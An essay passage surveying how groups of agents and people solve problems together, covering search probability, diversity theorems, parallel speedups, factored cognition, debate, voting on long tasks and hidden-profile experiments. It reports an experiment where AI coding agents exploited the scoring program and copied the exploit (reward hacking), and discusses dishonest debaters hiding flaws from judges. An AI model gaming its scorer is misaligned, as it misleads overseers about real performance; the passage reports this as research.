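On many problems, one success is enough. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

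1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% with 100 attempts and 95% with 300. A majority vote would be useless here because about 99% of the attempts fail.

Communication can improve on the formula by preventing members from repeating each other's attempts. Suppose a lock has 100 possible codes. If a hundred people each try one code at random, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them opens it. If they divide the codes among themselves, they are certain to open it.

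The group also has to recognise a success. This is easy with a lock, or with the factors of 8,633, since anyone can multiply 89 by 97. Judging an essay or a business plan can be as hard as writing one. Suppose p is 1% for each attempt, and the group uses a test that every correct answer passes, but so do 2% of wrong ones. In 10,000 attempts, about 100 correct answers and 198 wrong ones will pass. If the group picks one of these at random, it will be right 34% of the time. A million attempts wouldn't improve this figure. Beyond a certain point, the group should spend its effort on better tests.

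If p is zero, the formula gives zero for every n. An average success rate can hide problems for which p is zero. Suppose an agent succeeds in 1% of its attempts across a set of problems, but has a 2% chance on each problem in one half and no chance on the rest. A hundred attempts at each problem would then solve 43% of the set, and no number of attempts would solve more than half. Solving the others would require something other than separate full attempts, such as members building on each other's partial results.

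A single mind could make the same n attempts one after another, learning from each failure, but at the speed of one member it would take n times as long.

### Teams that search in different ways

Adding more members won't help if they all get stuck in the same places. Lu Hong and Scott Page based a well-known argument for diversity on this point in their 2004 paper, *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*.

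Hong and Page simulated agents looking for the highest number on a ring of 2,000 positions, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Every agent had three different step sizes between 1 and 12. An agent at position 100 with steps of 2, 5 and 9 would check positions 102, 105 and 109, move if it found a higher number, and repeat until none of its steps led to a higher one. There are 1,320 such agents, counting different orders of the same steps separately. In a team, whenever one agent got stuck, the next took over from that position, and the team stopped only when no agent could improve. Hong and Page compared a team of the ten agents that did best alone with a team of ten chosen at random. The random team usually found higher numbers. The best agents tended to have similar steps, so they got stuck in similar places.

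Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which assumes that agents never make a solution worse, that no agent always finds the best solution, that one agent is better on average than all the others, and that for any solution short of the best, some agent can improve it. If a huge pool of agents is drawn at random, with repeats allowed, the top performers will all be copies of the single best agent, so a team of them gets stuck wherever that agent does. A large enough random team will almost certainly include every type of agent, so some member can always improve the solution until the team reaches the best one.

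The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized this work in 2014 in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*. Thompson gave a counterexample to Hong and Page's theorem as published, though the theorem can be repaired by assuming that no two solutions are equally good. Thompson's main complaint was that the repaired theorem is trivial, because it compares a team of clones with a team that is assumed never to get stuck, and so has no implications for diversity in real groups. Thompson also argued that the random team in the simulation succeeded because of its randomness.

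The philosopher Daniel Singer replied to the last point in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019). In Singer's view, choosing a team at random helped because it usually produced a wider range of step sizes. Patrick Grim, Singer and colleagues found a more serious limit in the same year. On Hong and Page's ring, an agent can't infer anything about neighbouring positions from the value of one position. When Grim and colleagues made the values change more smoothly, the team of the best performers could outperform the randomly chosen team. Skill at searching one part of a smoother ring carries over to other parts, so a high average score is a better sign of ability there.

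Thompson is right that the theorem proves little. Its assumptions nearly contain its conclusion, and it doesn't specify how large or varied a real team should be. The simulation is better evidence, but only for the claim that copies of the best searcher can be a poor team on problems where ability doesn't transfer. Neither result shows that a group can beat every possible individual, since a single agent with all the team's step sizes would get stuck only where the whole team does.

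Free communication can also destroy a team's initial variety. Bakker (2026), in *Full Visibility Makes Agent Swarms Converge Prematurely*, ran groups of 32 AI coding agents on a hard optimisation problem and varied only how many of the others each agent could see. When every agent could see all the programs and scores, they copied the best one. More than half the agents were soon working on versions of a single program, a point they reached about twice as fast as groups where each agent saw only three or six others. That program had only a small lead when they settled on it. After the fully visible groups stalled, the groups with limited visibility went on to gain 5 to 16 times more on a separate test that the agents could not see.

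Copying also spread cheating. Once one agent found a way to exploit the scoring program, nearly all the agents in the fully visible groups copied it, and over 90% of their late gains disappeared on the hidden test. This happened in all four fully visible runs, but in only one of 13 runs with limited visibility. Bakker's results come from three or four runs per condition, mostly on one problem. A smaller experiment with another model and problem showed the same early convergence.

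This is consistent with the proof that sharing everything is always best, because the proof assumes that the agents follow the best joint plan. Such a plan could assign half of them to keep working on programs that are currently behind. Bakker's agents had no such plan, so each one copied the leader, which was locally sensible.

### Dividing the work

When members do different parts of a job, the limit comes from the order of the steps. Let W be the total work in hours and C the length of the critical path, which is the longest chain of steps that must happen one after another. With n equally fast workers,

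finishing time ≥ the larger of W/n and C

Suppose a team is preparing a report based on 12 interviews. Planning takes 2 hours, each interview takes 3, analysing them all takes 4, and writing takes 6. Only one person can work on each interview or other step, but different people can do interviews at the same time. One person needs 48 hours to do all the work, and the critical path is 2 + 3 + 4 + 6 = 15 hours. Three people can't finish in less than 16 hours, a third of the total, and they actually need 24 because two of them have nothing to do during the planning, analysis and writing. Twelve people finish in 15 hours, and a thirteenth wouldn't reduce that time.

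The computer designer Gene Amdahl made a similar argument about parallel computers in 1967. If a share f of the work has to be done by one worker and the rest can be divided perfectly, then n workers are faster than one by a factor of

1 / (f + (1 − f)/n)

In the example, f is 12/48, or 25%. The formula gives a factor of 2 for three workers and 3.2 for twelve, which matches the times above. For unlimited workers, it gives a factor of 4, or 12 hours. The critical path gives a stricter limit of 15 hours, because two people can't finish a 3-hour interview faster by splitting it.

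A simple method gets reasonably close to these limits. Ronald Graham proved in the 1960s that if no worker sits idle while a step is ready to start, the job takes at most W/n + C, which is never more than twice the shortest possible time. Better planning can therefore at most halve the time, and a larger improvement requires changing the job itself.

In 1988, John Gustafson responded to Amdahl by pointing out that people with more workers often take on bigger jobs. If 120 people did one interview each, and the analysis and writing took no longer than before, they would finish in the same 15 hours. One person would need 372 hours, so the team would be almost 25 times faster. The speedup is useful only if someone needs all 120 interviews.

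A single worker 12 times as fast as an ordinary one would finish the original report in 4 hours, while the team of twelve would take 15. On the equal-resources reading, the team therefore does much worse than the single fast worker, though it is still more than three times as fast as one ordinary worker.

Real AI teams also lose efficiency by using extra tokens. *Import AI 475* (Clark, 2026) reports an analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord in which four agents needed about twice as many tokens as one agent to reach the same performance. Each of the four used half as many tokens as the single agent, so they could in theory finish in half the time. Amdahl's law doesn't include this loss, since a waiting worker uses no tokens. The futurist Ramez Naam likewise concludes in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026) that extra agents mostly add speed and help much less with harder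 problems.

### Simulating swarms on task graphs

In research, nobody knows the steps in advance, and most of them lead nowhere. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates groups of agents on jobs of this kind. Each job is a graph of steps, with an arrow from each step to the ones it makes possible. A step might be a recipe for training a language model, and the steps after it are variations on that recipe. Some steps combine several earlier ones.

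Chai fitted the branching and merging of these graphs to two real graphs, recorded while AI systems searched for better ways to train a language model and an image generator. A typical simulated graph has about 723 steps in 17 layers. Deeper steps take longer, from 1 unit of time at the top to 10 at the bottom. About five in six variations near the top improve on the version they started from, compared with only about one in three at the bottom.

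In Chai's standard swarm, whenever an agent runs out of steps, a coordinator starts a new agent on any step that is ready. Chai measures progress partly by coverage, the share of all steps the swarm has finished, which rewards division of labour. The other measure is the best score, the value of the best recipe found so far, which rewards search. Chai claims that, under suitable conditions, simulations like these can roughly predict which structure suits a swarm and how its performance grows with its size.

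The settings alone give a rough limit on the speedup from extra agents. The steps in a typical graph add up to about 3,000 units of time, and a chain from the top layer to the bottom takes about 94, so a swarm of any size can finish the whole graph at most about 32 times faster than one agent. The best recipe is usually near the bottom, 94% of the way down in the graph from the real language-model search. Even an agent that knew where to find the recipe would first have to finish every step the recipe builds on, which is usually much more work than a single chain because many steps combine several earlier ones.

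A swarm can also explore several graphs at once by restarting the whole search in different directions. Chai gives each graph its own level of promise. The best recipe in a typical graph scores about 0.83, but about one graph in six contains a recipe that scores at least 0.95. If six agents divide one graph between them, they can finish it up to six times sooner, but the chance that it contains such a recipe is still only about one in six. If each agent explores its own graph to the end, they take as long as a single agent would take to explore one graph, but under the search formula they have a 67% chance of finding at least one such recipe.

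## Theory and tests: whether hard thinking can be split into small steps

Dividing a job helps only if each part is small enough for one member to do. An ideal individual can imitate any group with the same resources, but it is much less clear that enough limited minds can imitate a far more capable one. If they can, a collective superintelligence needs only enough members and good organisation. Otherwise, a group will be unable to solve some problems, however many members it has and however well they communicate.

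### The case that any thinking can be split

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described a machine that reads one symbol at a time from a tape, looks up a rule, writes a symbol and moves one square left or right. With enough tape and time, it can compute anything a modern computer can. A clerk with a rulebook could carry out each step without knowing what the calculation was for, so enough clerks could run any program, including one for an artificial intelligence. Human brains also suggest that simple parts can do hard thinking together, since a brain can understand physics even though none of its roughly 86 billion neurons does.

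This way of thinking can be extremely slow. Suppose a second of human thought takes 100 trillion signals between neurons, and people take the place of the neurons, each handling one signal a second. All eight billion people on Earth would need about three and a half hours to produce that second of thought.

In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) proved a version of the argument for language models. A model can attend to only a limited amount of text at once, called its context. In their design, a model can pause, give a smaller question to a fresh copy of itself, and get back only the answer. The copy can do the same. If a computation takes T steps, each copy needs room for only the original problem and an amount of text proportional to the logarithm of T, whereas a model that writes out all its work in one context needs room for all T steps.

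One way to do this is to trace a Turing machine's work backwards. To find out what a square of the tape holds after step 1,000, a copy asks what that square and its two neighbours held after step 999, and the copies that receive those questions ask about step 998. Each question is short, but going back 30 steps takes more than 200 trillion questions. Fewer than a thousand of them are distinct, so a shared record of answers would save nearly all the work. Yang and colleagues note that their basic model has no such record.

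The theorem guarantees that every problem a computer can solve can be split into small steps, but it doesn't help anyone find those steps, because the copies follow a program that somebody has already written.

### Humans consulting humans

In 2016, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a more natural way to split up thinking. In his proposal, a person called Hugh has a machine that answers questions exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on without end. Christiano called this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH".

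Suppose Hugh and his copies each work for an hour and ask up to ten questions, and the chain stops after six levels of copies. More than 1.1 million Hughs can then work on one problem. If the first Hugh has to decide whether a city should build a tram line, he might ask one copy to estimate the cost. Several levels down, another copy might be working out the price of a tonne of steel without knowing anyone is planning a tram.

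Factored cognition is the idea of solving hard problems by repeatedly splitting them into self-contained parts. Goldhaber and Evans, in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, call a part self-contained if someone could solve it without knowing about the wider task. This is stricter than ordinary teamwork, where everyone usually knows the overall goal.

Christiano wanted to use the idea to train AI. Developers can collect many examples of what a person does in ten minutes, but very few of what a person does in ten years. They could train a model to imitate short stretches of human work, have many copies of it cooperate, train a new model to imitate the whole group, and repeat. Each new model would be more capable if a group of thinkers who each work briefly can do what one thinker can do over a long time. Christiano never expected the group to beat every possible individual, and agreed that it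 could do no better than one human with unlimited time to think.

### Insights that may not survive the split

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) set out the case against in MIRI's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, which includes Christiano's replies. He imagined smart people who know only arithmetic and who each work for one day, long enough to learn algebra, before someone else takes over. He asked how they could ever invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that requires a real understanding of calculus. He argued that no everyday metaphor explains the method well enough for someone to design with it, and that people who didn't understand calculus would be unlikely to invent such a metaphor. He wasn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 who lived for one day each would even invent the wheel.

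Yudkowsky accepted that such people could operate a machine smarter than themselves. The philosopher John Searle had imagined someone who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding any Chinese. In the same way, the one-day workers could run an AI program by hand. But then the program would be doing the thinking, and they would still need someone to write it.

This example depends heavily on the one-day limit. People who live for decades invented Hessian-free optimization, and they relied on notes left by people who had died. So human thinking can be split to some extent, and the dispute is about how short the shifts can be before splitting stops working.

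Yudkowsky also argued that thinking for longer doesn't always mean thinking better. Some Go programs might improve their moves for a while and then get stuck. Training a second program to start where the first one finished would not help if neither could tell good moves from bad ones. DeepMind's AlphaGo kept improving because the rules of Go determine who has won. Christiano replied that people would eventually converge on good enough answers to the questions that matter, even if each person had little time. He thought he and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether people can split up cognitive work, and suggested testing this on simple tasks where their predictions differed.

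The chimpanzee objection is about ability rather than time. One trained physicist can do physics that no number of chimpanzees could do, even if they cooperated and thought a thousand times faster. Some possible mind may be as far above humans as humans are above chimpanzees, in which case no number of humans could match it.

The usual reply is that humans crossed a threshold that chimpanzees did not. Language lets each person learn from a compressed record of earlier people's discoveries, while a chimpanzee learns mostly from its own life. People can also follow any written procedure. A bigger brain would learn faster but might not gain any new power comparable to language. Critics answer that if the step from chimpanzee to human brains unlocked something new, a step beyond human brains might too. Yudkowsky's paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which *New report* outlines, discusses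 how much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees comes from smarter individuals and how much from a one-time gain.

Chimpanzees show that a group's members need some minimum ability, but they are weak evidence for a second minimum above the human level, because we know of only one such minimum and can't tell how many there are.

### Arguments too long to check

A group that has split up a hard question also needs to know whether it can trust the combined answer. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano studied this problem in debates between people. Two debaters defended different answers to a physics question, and a judge who knew less had to choose between them. The debaters broke their claims into smaller ones until the judge could check one directly. Barnes and Christiano hoped that an honest debater could always lead the judge to the flaw in a dishonest argument.

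In practice, dishonest debaters could often build arguments with a fatal flaw that neither side could locate. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem and illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test proves that it isn't prime, but finding its factors is far harder. A dishonest debater who wants to show that it has no prime factors picks some number X and claims it has none below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but can't tell which without factoring the number. Splitting the claims further doesn't help, since each smaller range raises the same problem.

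This trick is easy to expose, because the honest debater can explain that factoring a number is much harder than testing whether it is prime. The physics arguments were harder to deal with, because a dishonest debater could repeatedly choose a reasonable-sounding claim that had about a 50% chance of being true even if their answer was wrong. After enough rounds, they would have several false claims to build on, and nobody would know which claims were false.

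Honest arguments were also long and fragile. In two examples, the debaters had made about 30 claims before they were halfway through an honest argument. If each of 30 claims has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that they are all right is only 74%. Checking a sample of the steps doesn't help much. If one step in 10,000 is wrong, a hundred people who each check a different step have a 1% chance of finding it.

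Barnes and Christiano suggest that experts can be justifiably confident about many things they could never prove to a layperson step by step. An expert may have spent years forming a concept, and may trust it because it has worked before. Without the concept, the same argument could be exponentially longer. Christiano had hoped that a group could handle arguments of that length by exploring only the important parts, but later decided this was too optimistic.

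Groups with a common goal face a milder version of the problem, because nobody is hiding mistakes on purpose. They can also stop splitting a question once it reaches a member with the right expertise. But an accidental mistake can be as hard to find as a deliberate one, and mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

### Programming in ten-minute shifts

Ought, a research organisation that studied factored cognition, ran an early test from September to November 2018. Programmers worked on a problem in relay, with ten minutes each. They could read the problem, edit a shared document of notes and write code. Each then handed over to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles. A simple one is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers.

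Goldhaber and Evans report that 103 volunteers working in relay spent a total of 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four. They estimated that one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The relay took an average of 72 minutes per problem, so its low success rate suggests that it was much worse than giving one person the same total time. Goldhaber and Evans call it only "probably less efficient", because they didn't run a proper comparison. The players were also new to this way of working, and only 25 of the problems had chains of more than five people.

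The longest chain had 41 players, who made a lot of progress but never got the right answer, probably because of one wrong line of code. The line stayed in the program until the end because nobody could both understand the program and find the mistake in ten minutes.

One player recalled opening ten-page documents and sometimes spending the whole shift reading. The player made the most progress when someone had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which didn't require understanding the whole problem.

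The experiment can't distinguish the effect of problems that resist splitting from the effect of notes that take too long to read. If each player had instantly absorbed everything the previous one knew, the relay would have been much like one person working without a break. The relay was also looser than HCH, because every player saw the full problem. Ought's *2018 12 31 progress update* (2018) explains that the purpose was to see how people would split problems without an imposed structure. Ought was building another app, Mosaic, for experiments in which each person would see only one question from a tree of questions.

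### A million moves without a mistake

AI agents can work through far longer chains than volunteers can. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. In earlier tests, leading models that wrote out the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks but soon failed completely with more.

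Even a small error rate makes it almost impossible to complete a task this long without a mistake. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right has a 37% chance of making 1,000 moves without an error. Its chance of making all 1,048,575 moves without an error is less than 1 in 10⁴⁵⁵.

Meyerson and colleagues gave every move to a new agent, which saw the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It replied with the next move and the position that would result. Several agents answered independently, and the system kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to the same rival, the chance that the right answer wins is

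pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

When p is 99.9%, the results are:

| Required lead, k | Chance of a wrong decision on one move | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 in 1,000 | less than 1 in 10⁴⁵⁵ |
| 2 | about 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | about 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

Each extra vote in the required lead makes errors about a thousand times rarer, so the lead only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of steps. The total cost is proportional to s × log s, where s is the number of steps. A billion-move task would need a lead of four to be as reliable as a million-move task with a lead of three, and would cost about 1,300 times as much. The votes on one move can happen at the same time, but the moves still have to happen in order.

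The method would fail with larger pieces. If each agent had to make 10,000 moves, only about one reply in 22,000 would be entirely correct, and the system would need a vast number of replies to get two correct ones that matched.

With a required lead of three votes, the system solved the 20-disk puzzle without a mistake. It used GPT-4.1-mini, a small and fairly cheap model. It also discarded badly formatted replies and those longer than 750 tokens, as signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. This reduced the number of moves on which several agents were wrong at once. Even so, one move needed 18 rounds of voting because some agents read a list of disks from the wrong end and treated the bottom disk on a peg as the top one.

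Meyerson and colleagues call this a "multi-agent advantage", meaning that the group solved a problem no single agent could. That holds if the single agent has to write out every move in one reply, but an agent that can write code could solve the puzzle with a short program at a tiny fraction of the cost. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a group can beat an individual with the same resources.

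The puzzle is also a weak test of discovery, because every agent received a complete recipe: if the last move didn't involve the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise; otherwise, make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish this kind of execution from insight, and their experiment tested only execution. In terms of Yudkowsky's example, they showed that workers can run a long program accurately once they have one.

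### Steps that most votes get wrong

Even with a recipe, voting works only if the right answer is the most common one at every step, as in the jury theorem. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested step-by-step voting with the model o4-mini on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of n pieces swap places along a line. The puzzle takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, so 13 pieces on each side take only 195, but the model failed in every run at this size.

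Most moves were easy, but on a few, the model was wrong more than half the time and kept making the same mistake, so extra votes didn't help. The number of moves was a poor guide to difficulty. GPT-5.2 with voting always succeeded with 14 pieces on each side, never with 15, and 96% of the time with 16.

Pushkin and Abbé got better results by giving agents slightly more to do. Whenever the votes on a move disagreed, agents predicted eight moves ahead, some of them starting from the previous position. They could then detect that a bad move led to trouble, or work up to a hard move from an easier one. Success rose from zero to 76% for o4-mini with 13 pieces and to 80% for GPT-5.2 with 17. So the smallest steps are not always best, because they can remove information an agent needs to detect its own mistake. Different models also tended to fail on different moves, which suggests that a mixed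 group could correct errors that copies of one model would share.

### When nobody supplies the steps

Some newer systems have to decide for themselves how to split a problem. Meyerson and colleagues tested this on a small scale with multiplication. Agents proposed ways to break a problem into two simpler ones, other agents voted on the proposals, and the process repeated up to a fixed depth. With enough votes, the group solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers, and it beat a single agent on both. But the agents didn't have to invent a method, because ways of splitting up multiplication are centuries old and appear in many textbooks.

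In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) had models work on texts more than ten times longer than the models could read at once. Each model wrote code to search the text, cut it up and call copies of itself on the pieces. Across four kinds of task, this improved GPT-5's results by a median of 26% over the common method of summarising old text to make room for new, at a similar cost. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini with recursion beat the larger GPT-5 without it on difficult long-text tasks, and cost less per question.

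In that case, many calls to a weaker model beat one call to a stronger model of the time, and used fewer resources. But the stronger model could have split up the text too. The tasks were also hard largely because they were long. Yang and colleagues ran experiments with a similar limitation. They trained a small model to analyse Go positions on a 4 × 4 board by calling copies of itself, and it handled longer searches than a model working in one context. It learned from examples produced by an exact solver, which had already worked out how to split each search.

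Splitting a problem well does not necessarily lead to a better answer. *OrchestraBench* (2026) scored how well Claude Sonnet 4.6 could break arithmetic problems into three steps. The model's steps matched the expected ones every time, but it also got every answer right without splitting the problems, so the test was too easy to show any benefit from splitting.

*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system for a much harder case, open research problems in mathematics. Its agents first agree on a strategy for a proof. One agent then splits the strategy into smaller problems and records which depend on which, so that others can work on independent parts at the same time. That agent's instructions require each part to be substantial and useful for the final proof. If a claim faces an unanswered objection from other agents, the planning agent must weaken the claim, avoid it or make it a separate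 problem. When a proof fails, the agents can use what went wrong to split the problem differently.

This gets closer to discovery, because nobody tells the agents which steps will work. But some of the steps may be as hard as the original problem. A mathematician can split a theorem into ten lemmas and find that nine are routine and the tenth is as hard as the theorem. The group then still needs a member who can prove the tenth lemma, or a better way to split the theorem.

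## Experiments on human groups

When a group splits up a problem, its members can combine their work only by telling each other what they know. Psychologists have spent decades measuring how much people gain and lose by working this way. Most of their experiments compare a group's performance with that of its individual members, but a few also show how far a group falls short of one person who has all its information.

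### Two people and a faint signal

*Optimally interacting minds* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2010) tested pairs of people on a simple visual judgement. Each pair watched two displays, one after the other, and each display showed six striped patches for 85 milliseconds. In one display, a single patch had slightly higher contrast than the rest. Each person privately chose the display they thought it was in. If they disagreed, they talked until they settled on a joint answer. Then they both found out which answer was correct.

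A person's sensitivity, s, measures how quickly their accuracy rises as the odd patch gets easier to see. Bahrami and colleagues compared each pair's sensitivity with four formulas, which make different assumptions about what people can tell each other:

| What the pair shares | Sensitivity of the pair | If s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 1 | If s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only, with a coin toss to settle disagreements | (s₁ + s₂)/2 | 1 | 0.65 |
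| Choices only, but they learn who is better and follow that person | the larger of s₁ and s₂ | 1 | 1 |
| Confidence | (s₁ + s₂)/√2 | 1.41 | 0.92 |
| The raw signal and how reliable it is | √(s₁² + s₂²) | 1.41 | 1.04 |

Confidence carries less information than the raw signal because it is a ratio. Let x be the difference in contrast that a person perceives, which is the true difference plus noise of typical size σ. The person's sensitivity, s, is proportional to 1/σ, and their confidence is x/σ. Someone can be confident because they saw a big difference badly or a small difference well, and the listener can't tell which. If two people add their confidences, each contributes noise of size 1, so the total noise is √2. The signal is proportional to s₁ + s₂, so the pair's sensitivity is (s₁ + s₂)/√2. If they shared x and σ separately, they could weight each x by 1/σ², and their sensitivity would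 be √(s₁² + s₂²).

Two equally sensitive observers do as well by sharing only their confidence as by sharing their raw signals. When one has a sensitivity of 1 and the other 0.3, sharing confidence makes the pair less accurate than its better member, while sharing raw signals makes it slightly more accurate. On a trial that the better member would get right 84% of the time and the worse member 62%, the pair would be right 82% of the time with shared confidence and 85% with shared raw signals. Sharing confidence makes the pair more accurate than its better member only if the worse member's sensitivity is more than about 41% (√2 − 1) of the better member's.

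People behaved much as the confidence formula predicts. Fifteen pairs with similar sensitivity clearly outperformed their better members. Bahrami and colleagues then secretly added visual noise to one person's display on some trials. The gain disappeared, and most pairs whose weaker member had less than 40% of the stronger member's sensitivity did worse than the stronger member alone. On a straight line fitted to the results, the break-even point is about 43%. Pairs who could see only each other's choices did no better than their better member, even though they learned the correct answer after every trial. Pairs who could talk outperformed their better member even when they never learned the correct answers.

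So pairs of equals can outperform both of their members. They also come close to the equal-resources limit on this task, √(s₁² + s₂²), which is what a single brain could achieve with both people's eyes. Larger groups may fall further short of the limit. In an earlier experiment by Sorkin and colleagues, performance increased more slowly with group size than the raw-signal formula predicted.

In principle, an unequal pair could recover what it loses by multiplying each person's confidence by that person's sensitivity before adding. The two people could estimate the sensitivities by keeping track of who is usually right. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2012) tested whether pairs would do this by always adding the noise to the same person's display and showing both members after every trial who had been right. Pairs who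 talked still did worse than their better member. Pairs who could not talk, but could see how far each other had moved a marker along a confidence scale, did about as well as their better member. Bahrami and colleagues suspect that people who talk treat each other's opinions as equally reliable, perhaps out of politeness or because the weaker member wants to contribute. When both members had equally clear displays, talking worked better than using the marker.

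Some of the benefit may not need any interaction. *Does interaction matter?* describes earlier work in which taking the more confident person's answer outperformed both individuals. But this rule depends on confidence being a good guide to accuracy. People also follow the more confident partner on questions where confidence misleads, and *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* cites experiments in which this made two people perform worse than one. Such questions resemble the trick questions on which majority votes fail, except that here a single confident person can mislead the group.

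### Facts that only one member knows

Both members of these pairs looked at the same kind of display, but in most meetings people know different things and meet to combine them. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) tested this with a design that psychologists now call a hidden profile. The facts that all members share favour the wrong option, and facts that only single members hold reveal the right one.

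Groups of four students chose the best of three imaginary candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C had four of each. In one hidden-profile version, each student read all four of A's bad points but only two of A's good ones, with no overlap between students. They also read all four of B's good points but only one of B's bad ones. Each student therefore had reason to prefer B, although the group together had all the information showing that A was better.

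Of the 18 groups whose members had all read everything, 83% chose A, compared with only 18% of the 38 groups with a hidden profile. Discussion didn't correct the students' first impressions. In the version that favoured B, 61% of students preferred B before they talked and 75% did afterwards. Stasser and Titus expected groups to share more if their members disagreed at the start, so they also tried a version that split support between B and C, but it didn't help.

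Stasser and Titus also asked students for their own choices before the discussion. Among students who had read all the information, 67% chose A. One person with all the information was therefore much more likely to choose well than a group of four who had it divided among them.

Later experiments found the same kind of failure. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, a 2012 meta-analysis of 65 studies by Lu, Yuan and McLeod found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full information. Larger groups talked longer and spent more of the discussion on facts everyone already knew.

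Stasser and Titus explained this partly by chance. A fact is more likely to come up when more members know it. In a group of four, if each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all four has a 76% chance of coming up, while a fact known to only one has a 30% chance. Members also tend to argue for the option they already prefer, so they are less likely to mention facts against it. The group then repeats shared facts, and *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* argues that people give repeated facts too much weight, as if each repetition were new evidence.

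The students in the original experiment had to hand back their descriptions before the discussion, so some facts may have stayed hidden because people forgot them. The students may also have disagreed about what makes a good president. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes addressed this possible disagreement by scoring each characteristic and paying people for choosing the best candidate. Their groups still chose the best candidate less often than they would have by guessing.

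*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) dealt with the memory problem by keeping each person's facts on the screen throughout. In the experiment, 281 groups of five people chose one of three imaginary cities to host a sporting event. With good facts counted as +1 and bad ones as −1, the best city, Eldoron, scored 6 and Myloria scored 2. But each person's own facts gave Myloria a score of 3 and Eldoron only 1 or 2. Of the 70 groups that had no help, 31% chose Eldoron, about the rate expected from picking a city at random.

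Alsobay and colleagues also recorded which facts came up in each discussion. If the unaided groups had added up the facts that their own members mentioned, 60% would have chosen Eldoron. Failing to mention facts therefore explains only part of the problem, since many groups heard enough to get the answer right and still got it wrong. Facts about Myloria, the city that looked best at first, had 86% more influence on the choice between the two cities than facts about Eldoron.

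Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt, in *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, removed the discussion. People first read one member's facts about some job candidates, and then read a transcript in which a group had exchanged all the information. They still hardly ever found the right candidate, because they judged the new facts in light of their first preference. Students who had read everything from the start did much better in Stasser and Titus's experiment, so the order in which facts arrive may matter a great deal. Besides receiving every fact, group members therefore have to be willing to rethink their judgement from scratch when new facts arrive.

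Researchers have tried to improve such discussions with AI facilitators that don't know the answer. In Alsobay and colleagues' experiment, a facilitator using the language model GPT-4o got groups to mention about three more of the 30 facts, but only 23% of those groups chose Eldoron, not a significant change. A GPT-5 facilitator had more success in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026). It summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued against early agreement. Of the 46 groups of three without a facilitator, 33% chose the best of three job candidates, compared with 57% of the 92 groups with one.

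This improvement may overstate how much better the groups used their information, because Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, and facilitated groups were much more likely to vote unanimously. Unaided groups mentioned an average of 1.7 of the six facts about the best candidate that only one member knew, and groups in the more talkative of the two facilitated conditions mentioned only 2.3. Members' initial views may also have been easier to correct, because each member's facts pointed to a different candidate, whereas everyone in Alsobay and colleagues' groups began with facts that favoured the same wrong city.

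A group that fails to find the best option doesn't always do worse than its members. *Process gains in group decision making* compared the choices of hidden-profile groups with those their members made before the discussion. The groups did better than their members had alone, but not as well as they could have without bad group habits. In Stasser and Titus's experiment, by contrast, just over 20% of students with partial information chose A before the discussion, and 18% of the groups chose it afterward. On this kind of task, the results are mixed even on the any-member reading.

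### Answers that members can check

Groups do much better when one member can show the others that an answer is right. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* connects this with hidden profiles, suggesting that people may overlook fewer facts if they believe their problem has a provable answer.

The psychologist Patrick Laughlin studied such problems with a code-breaking puzzle. Ten letters stand for the digits 0 to 9 in an unknown order. On each trial, the players propose a sum in letters, such as A + B, and receive the answer in letters. They then guess which digit one letter stands for and find out whether they are right. They try to break the code in as few trials as possible.

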